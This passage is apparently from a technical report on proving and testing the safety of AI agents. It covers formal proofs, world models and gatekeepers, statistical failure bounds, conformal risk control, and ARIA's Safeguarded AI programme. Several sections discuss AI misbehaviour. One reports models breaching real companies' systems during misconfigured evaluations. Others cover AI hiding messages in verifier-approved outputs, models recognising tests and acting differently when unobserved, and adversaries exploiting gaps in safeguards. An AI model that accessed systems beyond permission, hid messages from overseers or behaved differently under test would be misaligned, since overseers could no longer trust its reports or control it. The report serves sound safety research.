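Even so, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists a substantial number of assumptions. The proofs assume that the hardware works as modelled, that about 340 lines of low-level code (in the version for ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover leaks through timing, and neither does the secrecy rule for the refund agent. The list is useful because an engineer looking for a remaining fault has far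 less to inspect than the whole kernel.

### Where these proofs stop

An agent can do harm through actions the policy permits. With a proven cap, it can still send $20,000 a day to the wrong people. It can also cost the retailer money without using the payment tool. Air Canada's chatbot only wrote a reply, so perfect controls on the airline's payments would not have prevented the loss.

The specification can be wrong too. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say they proved only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that errors are easier to find in the specification because it is a third of the code's length and uses simpler concepts.

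Like the proof about the gateway, this one assumes that the agent has no other route to the outside world. Schneider makes a similar point about a rule against sending messages, which works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the system can send one. Anthropic disclosed a false assumption of this kind in July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests. According to Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, the tests should have run in isolation but were misconfigured.

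Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This holds for the theorem, which already allows the model to choose any action. But a more capable model may be better at doing harm within the rules or at finding a gap in the assumptions, so those assumptions need more careful checking as models improve. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, a separate layer that restricts the whole process, in case something gets past the boundary. The retailer should also confirm that only the framework can make payments from the refund account, and repeat the check whenever the configuration changes.

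## Proofs that rest on a model of the world

To prove that the agent pays only for returned goods, the retailer would need a world model that covers the warehouse and the people who send parcels to it. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of research approaches to building such models and proving things relative to them. Its founding document, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is a position paper by 17 researchers, including David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

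### World model, specification and verifier

The paper defines a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. The specification should express the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where possible it should err on the side of including too many possible outcomes.

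In the formal version, a policy π chooses each action from what the system has observed so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because its designers may know the limits of a quantity without knowing how likely each value is. The specification ψ gives every pair (π, m) a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that nothing goes wrong today. The verifier computes a range for ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if that range is acceptable, say between 0.999 and 1.

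A guarantee can be weaker than certainty. A verifier might prove that a tank never overflows, or that the chance of an overflow is at most 1%. The weakest guarantee is an estimate that approaches a correct upper limit on that chance as the computer keeps running. It is the weakest because nobody knows when the computer has run long enough.

The paper ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

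| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against human ones | Ordinary language, read by an AI system | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts fully audit | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
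| 4 | Models proven to follow from physical laws | Logic with learned parts for human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules built from audited parts | The same search, using the system's internals |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
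| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator is only as reliable as the simulator. The retailer's daily refund cap comes close to level 5 in the first column because its proof assumes nothing about the customers.

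### A water tank

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a water tank. The tank must always hold between 100 and 1,000 litres, and once a minute the AI system chooses a pump setting u, from 0 to 30 litres a minute. The world model has one equation,

V′ = V + w − d

where V is the volume now, V′ the volume a minute later, w the water pumped in and d the water that people draw off. It also has three limits:

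- The pump delivers within 10% of its setting, so w is between 0.9u and 1.1u.
- People draw between 0 and 20 litres a minute.
- The gauge is accurate to within 10 litres.

The model **over-approximates**, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and probably some things that can't. It doesn't predict how much water people will use. Suppose the gauge reads 960 litres and the AI system requests the full 30. A forecast based on average use of 12 litres would put the next volume at 978. The over-approximating model gives a range from 957 to 1,003, so the tank might overflow.

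Each request goes to a gatekeeper, a short program that reads the gauge, m, and passes the request only if both of these hold:

m + 10 + 1.1u ≤ 1,000

m − 10 + 0.9u − 20 ≥ 100

Otherwise a backup rule sets the pump for that minute, turning it off if the gauge reads 500 or more and fully on if the gauge reads less.

The proof is by induction, as it was for the refund cap. Suppose the volume is within its limits now. If the gatekeeper passes the request, the two inequalities keep the volume within its limits a minute later. If the backup rule turns the pump off, the tank holds at least 490 litres and, over the next minute, gains nothing and loses at most 20. If the backup rule turns the pump fully on, the tank holds less than 510 litres and gains at most 33. It can't lose any, because the pump delivers at least 27 litres and people draw at most 20.

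The certificate is this argument in a form that a proof checker accepts. It proves that if the tank starts within its limits and the model's three limits hold, the volume stays between 100 and 1,000 litres forever, whatever the AI system requests. That puts the verifier at level 9 or 10 and the specification at level 3. The paper places hand-built world models at level 4 or 5, which seems high for this one because its limit on water use was taken from old meter records.

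The proof doesn't require analyzing the inside of the AI system, which could have a trillion weights. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected that the weights of a large model are far too complicated to reason about formally. Guaranteed Safe AI answers this objection by mostly avoiding such reasoning.

### When reality leaves the model

Suppose a pipe bursts when the tank holds 300 litres, draining 60 litres a minute. Even with the pump fully on, the volume falls by about 30 litres a minute. The certificate is still mathematically valid, but one of its assumptions is now false.

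A run-time monitor can detect this by comparing each reading with the range the model allows. With the pump fully on, the true volume should rise by at least 14 litres in two minutes. Two gauge errors in opposite directions could make that look like a fall of at most 6 litres. The burst pipe produces an apparent fall of at least 40 litres, so the monitor raises an alarm within two minutes.

But when the alarm sounds, the backup rule can only run the pump, which is already fully on, so the volume will still reach 100 litres in less than seven minutes. The designers need a stronger backup, perhaps a valve that closes the outlet, and they would then have to make assumptions about the valve too. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's 17 authors, describes a general design of this kind in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A complicated controller runs the system, and the verifier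 checks only that the system stays in states from which a simpler controller could bring it back to safety.

In a comment under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but says it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. The tank example shows that monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and the monitor checks them.

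If someone can estimate how often the model fails, the guarantee can include that estimate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per minute, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes at length, expects that guarantees about the physical world will cover only short periods at best. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough, provided the system has to pass verification again before it continues. However, daily verification leaves the yearly figure at 59% unless the checks also update the model and so lower ε.

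### Biology and people

Dickson's main objection is that a proof is about a model, and models of the physical world are simplified and uncertain. For example, he says the engineers of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none about the landing. He adds that applying even a perfect set of physical laws would require detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which nobody can collect for a human body.

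Ammann accepts that no model matches the world exactly, but argues that a model can still be accurate. The tank example supports this, because the engineers could allow for a 10-litre error in their proof and so did not need a perfect gauge or a theory of why people turn on taps.

The answer works less well when the honest range is very wide. People can do almost anything with a chatbot's reply, so under a model that allows for all of it, only silence can be proved harmless. Ammann concedes much of this, and thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots. That excludes most of what the retailer's agent writes.

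Researchers disagree about what a safety proof in biology would have to show. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that machines that make DNA should carry proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to require a proof that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, which he said would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro says they meant instead that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. That is much easier to prove, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

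*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is more ambitious. It gives the example of an AI system that verifies that the risk from any genetic sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson believes that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating the whole body. Ammann suggests a simpler test, which pairs each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells and checks whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus can't infect a human. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, which is expected because it over-approximates the risk. But it covers only human infection, so a virus that destroys wheat would pass. Its calculations are also beyond current methods, and Ammann says the same of the wider scheme.

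Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. The paper's defence is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps with the tank, where an engineer can check an assumption such as "at most 20 litres a minute". It helps less when the assumption is that no permitted sequence causes harm, because that is very hard to test. Hatfield-Dodds also complains, fairly, that advocates point to narrow, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, and to dangerous general AI to argue that it is needed.

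### Uncertainty about which theory is true

Engineers may not know which of several world models is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes keeping many models, updating the probability of each as data arrive, and judging an action by the most pessimistic model that is still plausible.

A simple version of the bound goes as follows. Let T* be the true theory, D the data so far, and p a number no larger than the probability that T* had before any data. For any small δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

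P(harm | T*, D) ≤ max P(harm | T, D), taken over all theories T with P(T | D) ≥ δp

The bound holds whenever T* is one of the theories on the right, so it can fail only if misleading data push the probability of T* below δp. By Bayes' rule, 1/P(T* | D) equals P(D) / (P(T*) × P(D | T*)). Its average over the data that T* could produce is at most 1/P(T*), because the probabilities P(D) sum to at most 1. A positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So the chance that P(T* | D) falls below δ × P(T*) is at most δ, and so is the chance that it falls below δp.

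Suppose the tank's operators want to switch the pump off for an hour. They start with two theories they consider equally likely. If there is no leak, the chance of the tank running low is 0.1%, and if there is a hidden leak, it is 50%. With δ at 5%, the threshold δp is 2.5%. After some readings, the leak theory has a probability of 4%, so it still counts toward the bound. The bound is therefore 50%, and the pump stays on. After more readings, the leak theory's probability drops to 1%, below the threshold, and the bound falls to 0.1%.

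The bound assumes that the true theory is on the list. If the real danger is a digger that cuts the main, and no theory includes diggers, the bound may be far too low. A longer list reduces this risk but makes the bound more cautious. With a million equally likely theories, each one counts until its probability falls below one in 20 million, and some of them will predict disaster from almost any action. The operators also have to calculate the probabilities correctly. Exact calculation is usually infeasible, so *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests approximating it with neural networks, which should improve with more computing power. Until the networks converge, the bound rests on an approximation of unknown quality.

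### Proof against a strong adversary

In a comment under Ammann's reply, Omohundro restates the case that he and Tegmark made in their 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. He argues that a complex system without a proof of safety very probably has flaws, and that a sufficiently powerful AI system will find and exploit them. Testing doesn't help enough, in his view, because the adversary may think of attacks that the testers didn't try. He concludes that any defence that works against such an adversary must include proof.

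This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, and practical evidence supports it. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a programme called HACMS that put formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles. The components withstood sustained attack by expert teams, even in a helicopter built to carry a crew.

However, a proof covers only the attacks that its model includes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Omohundro accepts that defence against physical attack requires a model of the device and of what the attacker can do to it. A strong adversary would then look for a mistake in that model. Proof leaves the adversary far fewer places to look, which is very valuable, but the word "only" in the title is a stronger claim.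 Proof may be necessary but not sufficient against such an adversary.

Dickson raises the related problem of how a buyer can know that their machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden wiring or manufacturing fault. Ammann proposes tying the certificate to the machine cryptographically and using tamper-resistant hardware. This helps, but the buyer still has to trust whoever made the hardware.

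An AI system might also do harm through outputs that the verifier approves, for instance by hiding messages in them. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the approved answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. The tank's gatekeeper lacks this protection, so when all 31 whole-number pump settings are safe, the AI system's choice among them can convey almost five bits a minute to anyone watching the pump.

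### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas that this report covers is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Its budget is £59 million, according to the programme's web page.

The original plan had three parts. Mathematicians would develop a common language for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA lists 22 projects on this theoretical work. One organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI systems that use the language. Other teams would apply the results to physical systems such as energy networks. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

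Two of the three parts have since changed. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million award. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money into the tools. It then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. In its call for proposals, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs of the main security properties. Outside teams will then attack the finished software.

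The programme's political aim has also shrunk. ARIA had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann, who now directs the programme, judges in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

These figures measure money and intentions. ARIA presents the cybersecurity projects as a test of whether the method works at scale. The most developed physical application on ARIA's page is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains by the start-up HASH, which has involved a lot of work on the world model before anything is proved with it. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes, and is now working with companies to test AI tools.

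ARIA's shift to cybersecurity makes the modelling easier, because a world model for software can consist mainly of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. But ARIA says it shifted because of urgency, so the change is not evidence that models of physical systems had failed.

### What cheaper proofs change

Writing proofs used to be the most laborious part of verification, as it was for seL4, but AI systems have become much better at it. In early 2025 Ammann reported that their success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

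The same division of labour extends to physical systems through certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that keeps falling until the system settles. Finding one for a power grid by hand may be hopeless, but an AI system can search for one, and the checker then only has to confirm that the number always falls.

None of this makes the world model more accurate. In the tank example, an AI system could write the proof at almost no cost, but the limit of 20 litres a minute still comes from meters. Ammann argues in her thesis that as machines do more of the proving, trust in the result depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit carefully. AI systems can help by drafting models and suggesting cases that a draft leaves out. Dickson doubts that they will help enough with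 modelling before they are dangerous. Ammann expects useful help much sooner, but she wouldn't fully automate the modelling, because a mistaken or misaligned assistant could then write its errors into the assumptions.

When proofs take little effort, it is practical to find out how wrong a model can be before the guarantee fails. The engineer can redo the tank proof with a limit of 25 litres a minute instead of 20, and it still works once the gatekeeper uses the new figure. The proof holds for limits up to 27, the least the pump delivers when fully on. Above that, the tank can run dry. She now needs records of water use to check how often people draw more than 27 litres a minute.

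## Statistical bounds from testing

Suppose the engineer picks 10,000 minutes at random from a year of meter records and finds none in which people drew more than 27 litres. She can put an upper limit on how often that happens, but she can't conclude that it never does. The retailer's test used the same calculation to put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the error rate after 1,000 requests without a mistake.

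### No failures in n trials

Let p be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about −ln(0.05)/n. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the limit is about 3/n. For the engineer's 10,000 clean minutes, the limit is 0.03%.

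Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If the retailer's staff needed two minutes to check each decision, the checking would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of work for one person.

The 95% means that, across many tests, the method gives a limit that is too low at most 5% of the time. The limit rises to 4.6/n for 99% confidence. It also rises with failures, and at 95% confidence it is 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

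Test requests can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the retailer's 1,000 requests are 50 complaints, each reworded 20 times. If the agent handles all versions of a complaint alike, the test contains only 50 independent trials, and the limit is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

### Rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common target for the most dangerous failures in an airliner is at most one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion test hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish such rates.

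They also considered running several separately written programs and taking a vote. The retailer might likewise require two models to approve each refund. If each model wrongly approves one request in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will wrongly approve only one in a million. But models trained on similar text may well be fooled by the same stories. To confirm the one-in-a-million figure, the retailer would have to test the pair together, which again takes three million trials.

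According to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), if someone starts with no strong opinion about a system and then watches it run for some time without a failure, the chance that it will run equally long again without one is only about even. After 1,000 refunds without a failure, the retailer should give about even odds that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures. Much better odds require strong evidence from outside the test, such as a proof about the gateway.

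Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the calculation for driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough for the same claim about injuries. (Insurers can now also use claims records from driverless cars, as the next section explains.)

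### Hoeffding's inequality

Most tests find some failures, and failures differ in cost. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, covers the average of any quantity that stays between 0 and a known maximum B. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent cases,

true average ≤ observed average + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose the retailer checks 10,000 refunds and finds that wrong payments average $1 per request. No refund can reach $500, so B is 500. At 95% confidence, the added margin is $6.12, so the true average is at most $7.12 per request. At 100,000 requests a year, the observed average implies a loss of $100,000, while the upper bound is $712,000.

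The margin is large because the inequality must hold even in the most variable case, in which half the requests lose $500 and the rest lose nothing. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. For 1,000 trials without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 3.9% on the failure rate, thirteen times the 0.3% limit from the 3/n rule. When most losses are zero, bounds that also use the observed variation are much tighter.

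### Conformal risk control

So far the retailer has measured the error rate of the agent as it is. It could instead choose an acceptable rate and adjust the agent to meet it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for doing this with any model.

Suppose the software gives each refund decision a confidence score between 0 and 1. The agent acts alone if the score is at least λ and otherwise refers the request to staff, so a higher λ means more caution. The loss on a request is 1 if the agent acts alone and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise.

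The retailer needs a **calibration set**, a collection of past requests for which staff have worked out the right decision. Suppose it has 999 of them, with these results:

| λ | Requests the agent decides alone | Wrong decisions among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 950 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 870 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 790 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 610 | 3 |

For n calibration cases, a maximum loss of B and an acceptable average loss of α, the method picks the smallest λ for which

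n/(n + 1) × (average loss at λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 requests and a maximum loss of 1, the left side is the number of wrong decisions plus one, divided by 1,000. If the retailer accepts a 1% error rate, it can allow nine wrong decisions, so it sets λ to 0.8. This guarantees at most a 1% chance that the agent decides the next request on its own and gets it wrong.

The guarantee requires the 999 old requests and the new one to be **exchangeable**, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. To see why this is enough, suppose the retailer already knew the right decision for all 1,000 requests and picked the smallest λ that gives at most ten wrong decisions among them. The new request is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that its decision is wrong is at most 1%. In practice, the retailer doesn't know the result for the new request, so it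 counts that request as wrong. This makes λ at least as high as it would be with full knowledge, and since a higher λ makes the agent more cautious and never adds a wrong decision, the 1% limit still holds.

That last step can fail in practice. If the retailer also counts its staff's mistakes, and staff make more mistakes when more requests are referred to them, extra caution can raise the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail by almost any amount. They fix this by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that level of caution or any higher one.

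The 1% also applies to all requests, including those the agent passes on, so the error rate among the 79% it decides alone could be nearly 1.3%. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a λ that is too low. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues had software mark growths in images of the gut, and set it to miss no more than 10% of each growth on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average miss rate was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many single splits probably exceeded 10%. In a language experiment, they calibrated a question-answering system on 2,500 questions, with a loss based on how many words its best answer shared with a correct one. The target loss was 0.3, and the average was 0.2996.

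Very low error rates still require many calibration requests. Because B/(n + 1) can't exceed α, a target of one in a million requires 999,999 requests with no wrong decisions among them. With fewer requests, the method refers everything to staff.

### Randomised smoothing

Conformal risk control can fail if next month's requests differ from last month's. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because the tester generates the random cases. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses this method to prove that small changes to a picture can't alter a classifier's answer.

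The method makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to every brightness value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An ordinary classifier labels the copies, and the most common label is the answer. This whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier.

Suppose an attacker now changes the original picture slightly. The noisy copies of the changed picture come from nearly the same cloud of possibilities as before, so the vote can't move far. If the winning label had a share p of the votes, where p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label for every change of size less than

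R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, with black as 0 and white as 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve a point must be for a share p of the area under the curve to lie below it. It is 0 when p is 50%, about 1 when p is 84% and about 2 when p is 98%.

The formula comes from the worst possible classifier, which divides pictures into two groups along a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For this classifier, a change of size d lowers the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹, and the share reaches one half when d equals R. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other classifier with the same share does worse, and that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

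Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. Then p is at least 98.9% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.15. A change of size 1, which falls within that radius, could turn one value from black to white or shift each of 1,000 values by about 3% of the scale.

Cohen and colleagues certified a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 100,000 noisy copies per picture, which took 110 seconds each:

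| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Unlike the verifiers that analyse a network's weights, smoothing only has to run the network, so it works for a network of any size. But larger radii soon require too many runs to be practical. Even if every noisy copy of the input gets the same label, certifying a radius of 5σ at 99.9% confidence takes about 24 million copies.

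Like other proofs of local robustness, each certificate covers only small changes to one input. For text, the random changes must be edits such as deleting or replacing words, because a sentence has no brightness to adjust.

### Failures too rare to observe

If a failure is too rare to appear in a test of practical size, the tester can try to estimate its probability indirectly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several ways to do this on three small transformers of one, two and four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a model, given random input, would choose a particular word or word fragment as its next output. Wu and Hilton chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times per type of input. Each method could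 use only 65,536 runs.

**Importance sampling** makes a rare event common in testing, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in one customer message in a million and always causes the agent to make a wrong payment. A tester puts the phrase in half of the test messages, which makes it 500,000 times as common. Half the tests then fail, and dividing that rate by 500,000 gives the correct failure rate of one in a million. But the tester has to find the phrase first, and if a second phrase that the tester missed has the same effect, the estimate will be too low without any warning.

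The other approach, **activation extrapolation**, doesn't need an example of the failure. The tester records the numbers inside the model just before the output, splits each record into two parts, and assumes the parts vary independently. Any first part can then be paired with any second part, so 65,536 real records give about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output.

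Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods on average, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton point out that the order of the two can reverse. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

These results are a start, but they are far from a usable guarantee. The inputs were strings of independently drawn word fragments, and the failure was a single fragment of output. Wu and Hilton also adjusted the raw estimates using a formula fitted to outputs whose true probabilities they knew. A tester looking for an unknown failure has no known probabilities to fit the formula to. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities in the same range with a newer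 method that also uses the model's internal numbers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) covers commercial models and more realistic failures. Two messages that both get a safe reply in a single test may still differ in risk. The first might get a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the second once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues call a message's chance of getting a harmful reply its elicitation probability.

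The forecasts concern the most dangerous message in a large batch. The highest elicitation probability, meaning the highest chance that any one message gets a harmful reply, tends to rise in a regular way as the batch grows. Suppose it is 10⁻⁶ among 100 messages and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps shrinking by that factor with every tenfold increase in batch size, it will be about 2.7 among 10,000 messages and 1.8 among 100,000. The most dangerous message in the largest batch would then get a harmful reply about once in 60 tries, although no message in the 1,000-message test did so more than once in 10,000. In practice, the method fits the trend to the ten riskiest messages in the test.

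To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base models, they used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time.

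These forecasts help a developer decide what to fix before release, but they are weak guarantees. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and the method gives no bound at a stated confidence level. It also assumes that test messages and real messages come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the replies they receive.

### Changed users

Suppose the refund agent gets 0.1% of ordinary requests wrong but 5% of requests about goods from outside sellers. When outside-seller requests are 1% of the total, the overall error rate is about 0.15%. If the retailer opens its site to more outside sellers and these requests rise to 20% of the total, the error rate rises to about 1.1%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

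A retailer that knows how the mix has changed can correct for it by giving the under-represented requests more weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to do this for conformal risk control. But a sample of 1,000 requests with the old mix contains only about ten from outside sellers. Even if the agent got all ten right, the 95% upper limit on its error rate for that group would be 26%.

Without a correction, the guarantee weakens by at most the distance between the old and new mixes times the maximum loss. Here 19% of requests have moved from one group to the other, so a conformal guarantee of 1% becomes a guarantee of 20%. That allows for the case in which the agent gets every one of the extra requests wrong. (Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a bound for calibration cases that come from many different sources, but it adds up the distances for all 999 and would be useless here.)

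### Adversarial inputs

A failure rate measured on natural inputs does not apply when someone chooses inputs to cause failures. Suppose one in ten million natural messages makes the agent refund an order that the customer never returned. That rate is negligible in ordinary use, but a fraudster who finds such a message can send it from 200 accounts.

One version of conformal risk control accounts for attackers by replacing the loss on each calibration request with the worst loss over a list of possible changes to that request. The guarantee then covers an attacker who is limited to those changes. But the tester has to find the worst change, which for a neural network is again the hard problem of verification. A fraudster also isn't limited to rewording old requests.

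Paying experts to attack the agent is worthwhile because they may find faults that the retailer can repair. If they find none, it is harder to estimate the risk of a successful attack. Even if twenty experts each try for a week and fail, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because their attempts are not a random sample of what attackers will try.

### Model updates

A test covers only the version that the staff tested. The count of clean trials restarts at zero when the supplier replaces the model, and also when the retailer repairs a fault, since the repair may have introduced another one.

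Testing every new version also raises the chance that at least one stated limit is too low. If the retailer tests twelve versions a year and states a 95% limit for each, that chance could be as high as 60% a year. To have 95% confidence in all twelve limits, it needs 99.6% confidence in each, which raises each limit from 3/n to about 5.5/n.

Comparing the new version with the old one can save staff much of the checking. The retailer runs both versions on the same 100,000 recent requests, with the payment tool disconnected, and a program looks for decisions that differ. If none differ, the versions disagree on at most 0.003% of such requests, so the new version's error rate is at most the old limit plus 0.003%. If 400 differ, staff check only those. This works best for decisions with a simple form, such as pay, refuse or refer, because two versions will rarely write identical replies.

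### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 collections. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. This figure leaves out any case in which the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Both measurements describe models that suppliers have since replaced.

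*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compares a model that follows the rules everywhere with one that follows them only when it detects a cue that tests contain. If the two behave identically in every situation the test covers, they produce the same results with the same probabilities, so no analysis of those results can show which model the tester has.

The proof is short because the theorem assumes most of its conclusion, namely that two such models exist. Santos-Grueiro accepts that the result is conditional and that testing is still informative. The theorem doesn't show that a model with a clean record is likely to be the second kind. It resembles Agarwal's argument that two systems can agree on every input a tester tries. But here more tests of the same type don't help, because they all contain the cue.

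In one simulation, test results greatly underestimated how often an agent would fail in real use. The agent has to cross a ten-by-ten grid with lava in it. The safe path always has guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In real use, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. The second agent's test results would have given an upper bound of 0.015% on its failure rate with 95% confidence, but its failure rate in real use was more than 3,000 times higher.

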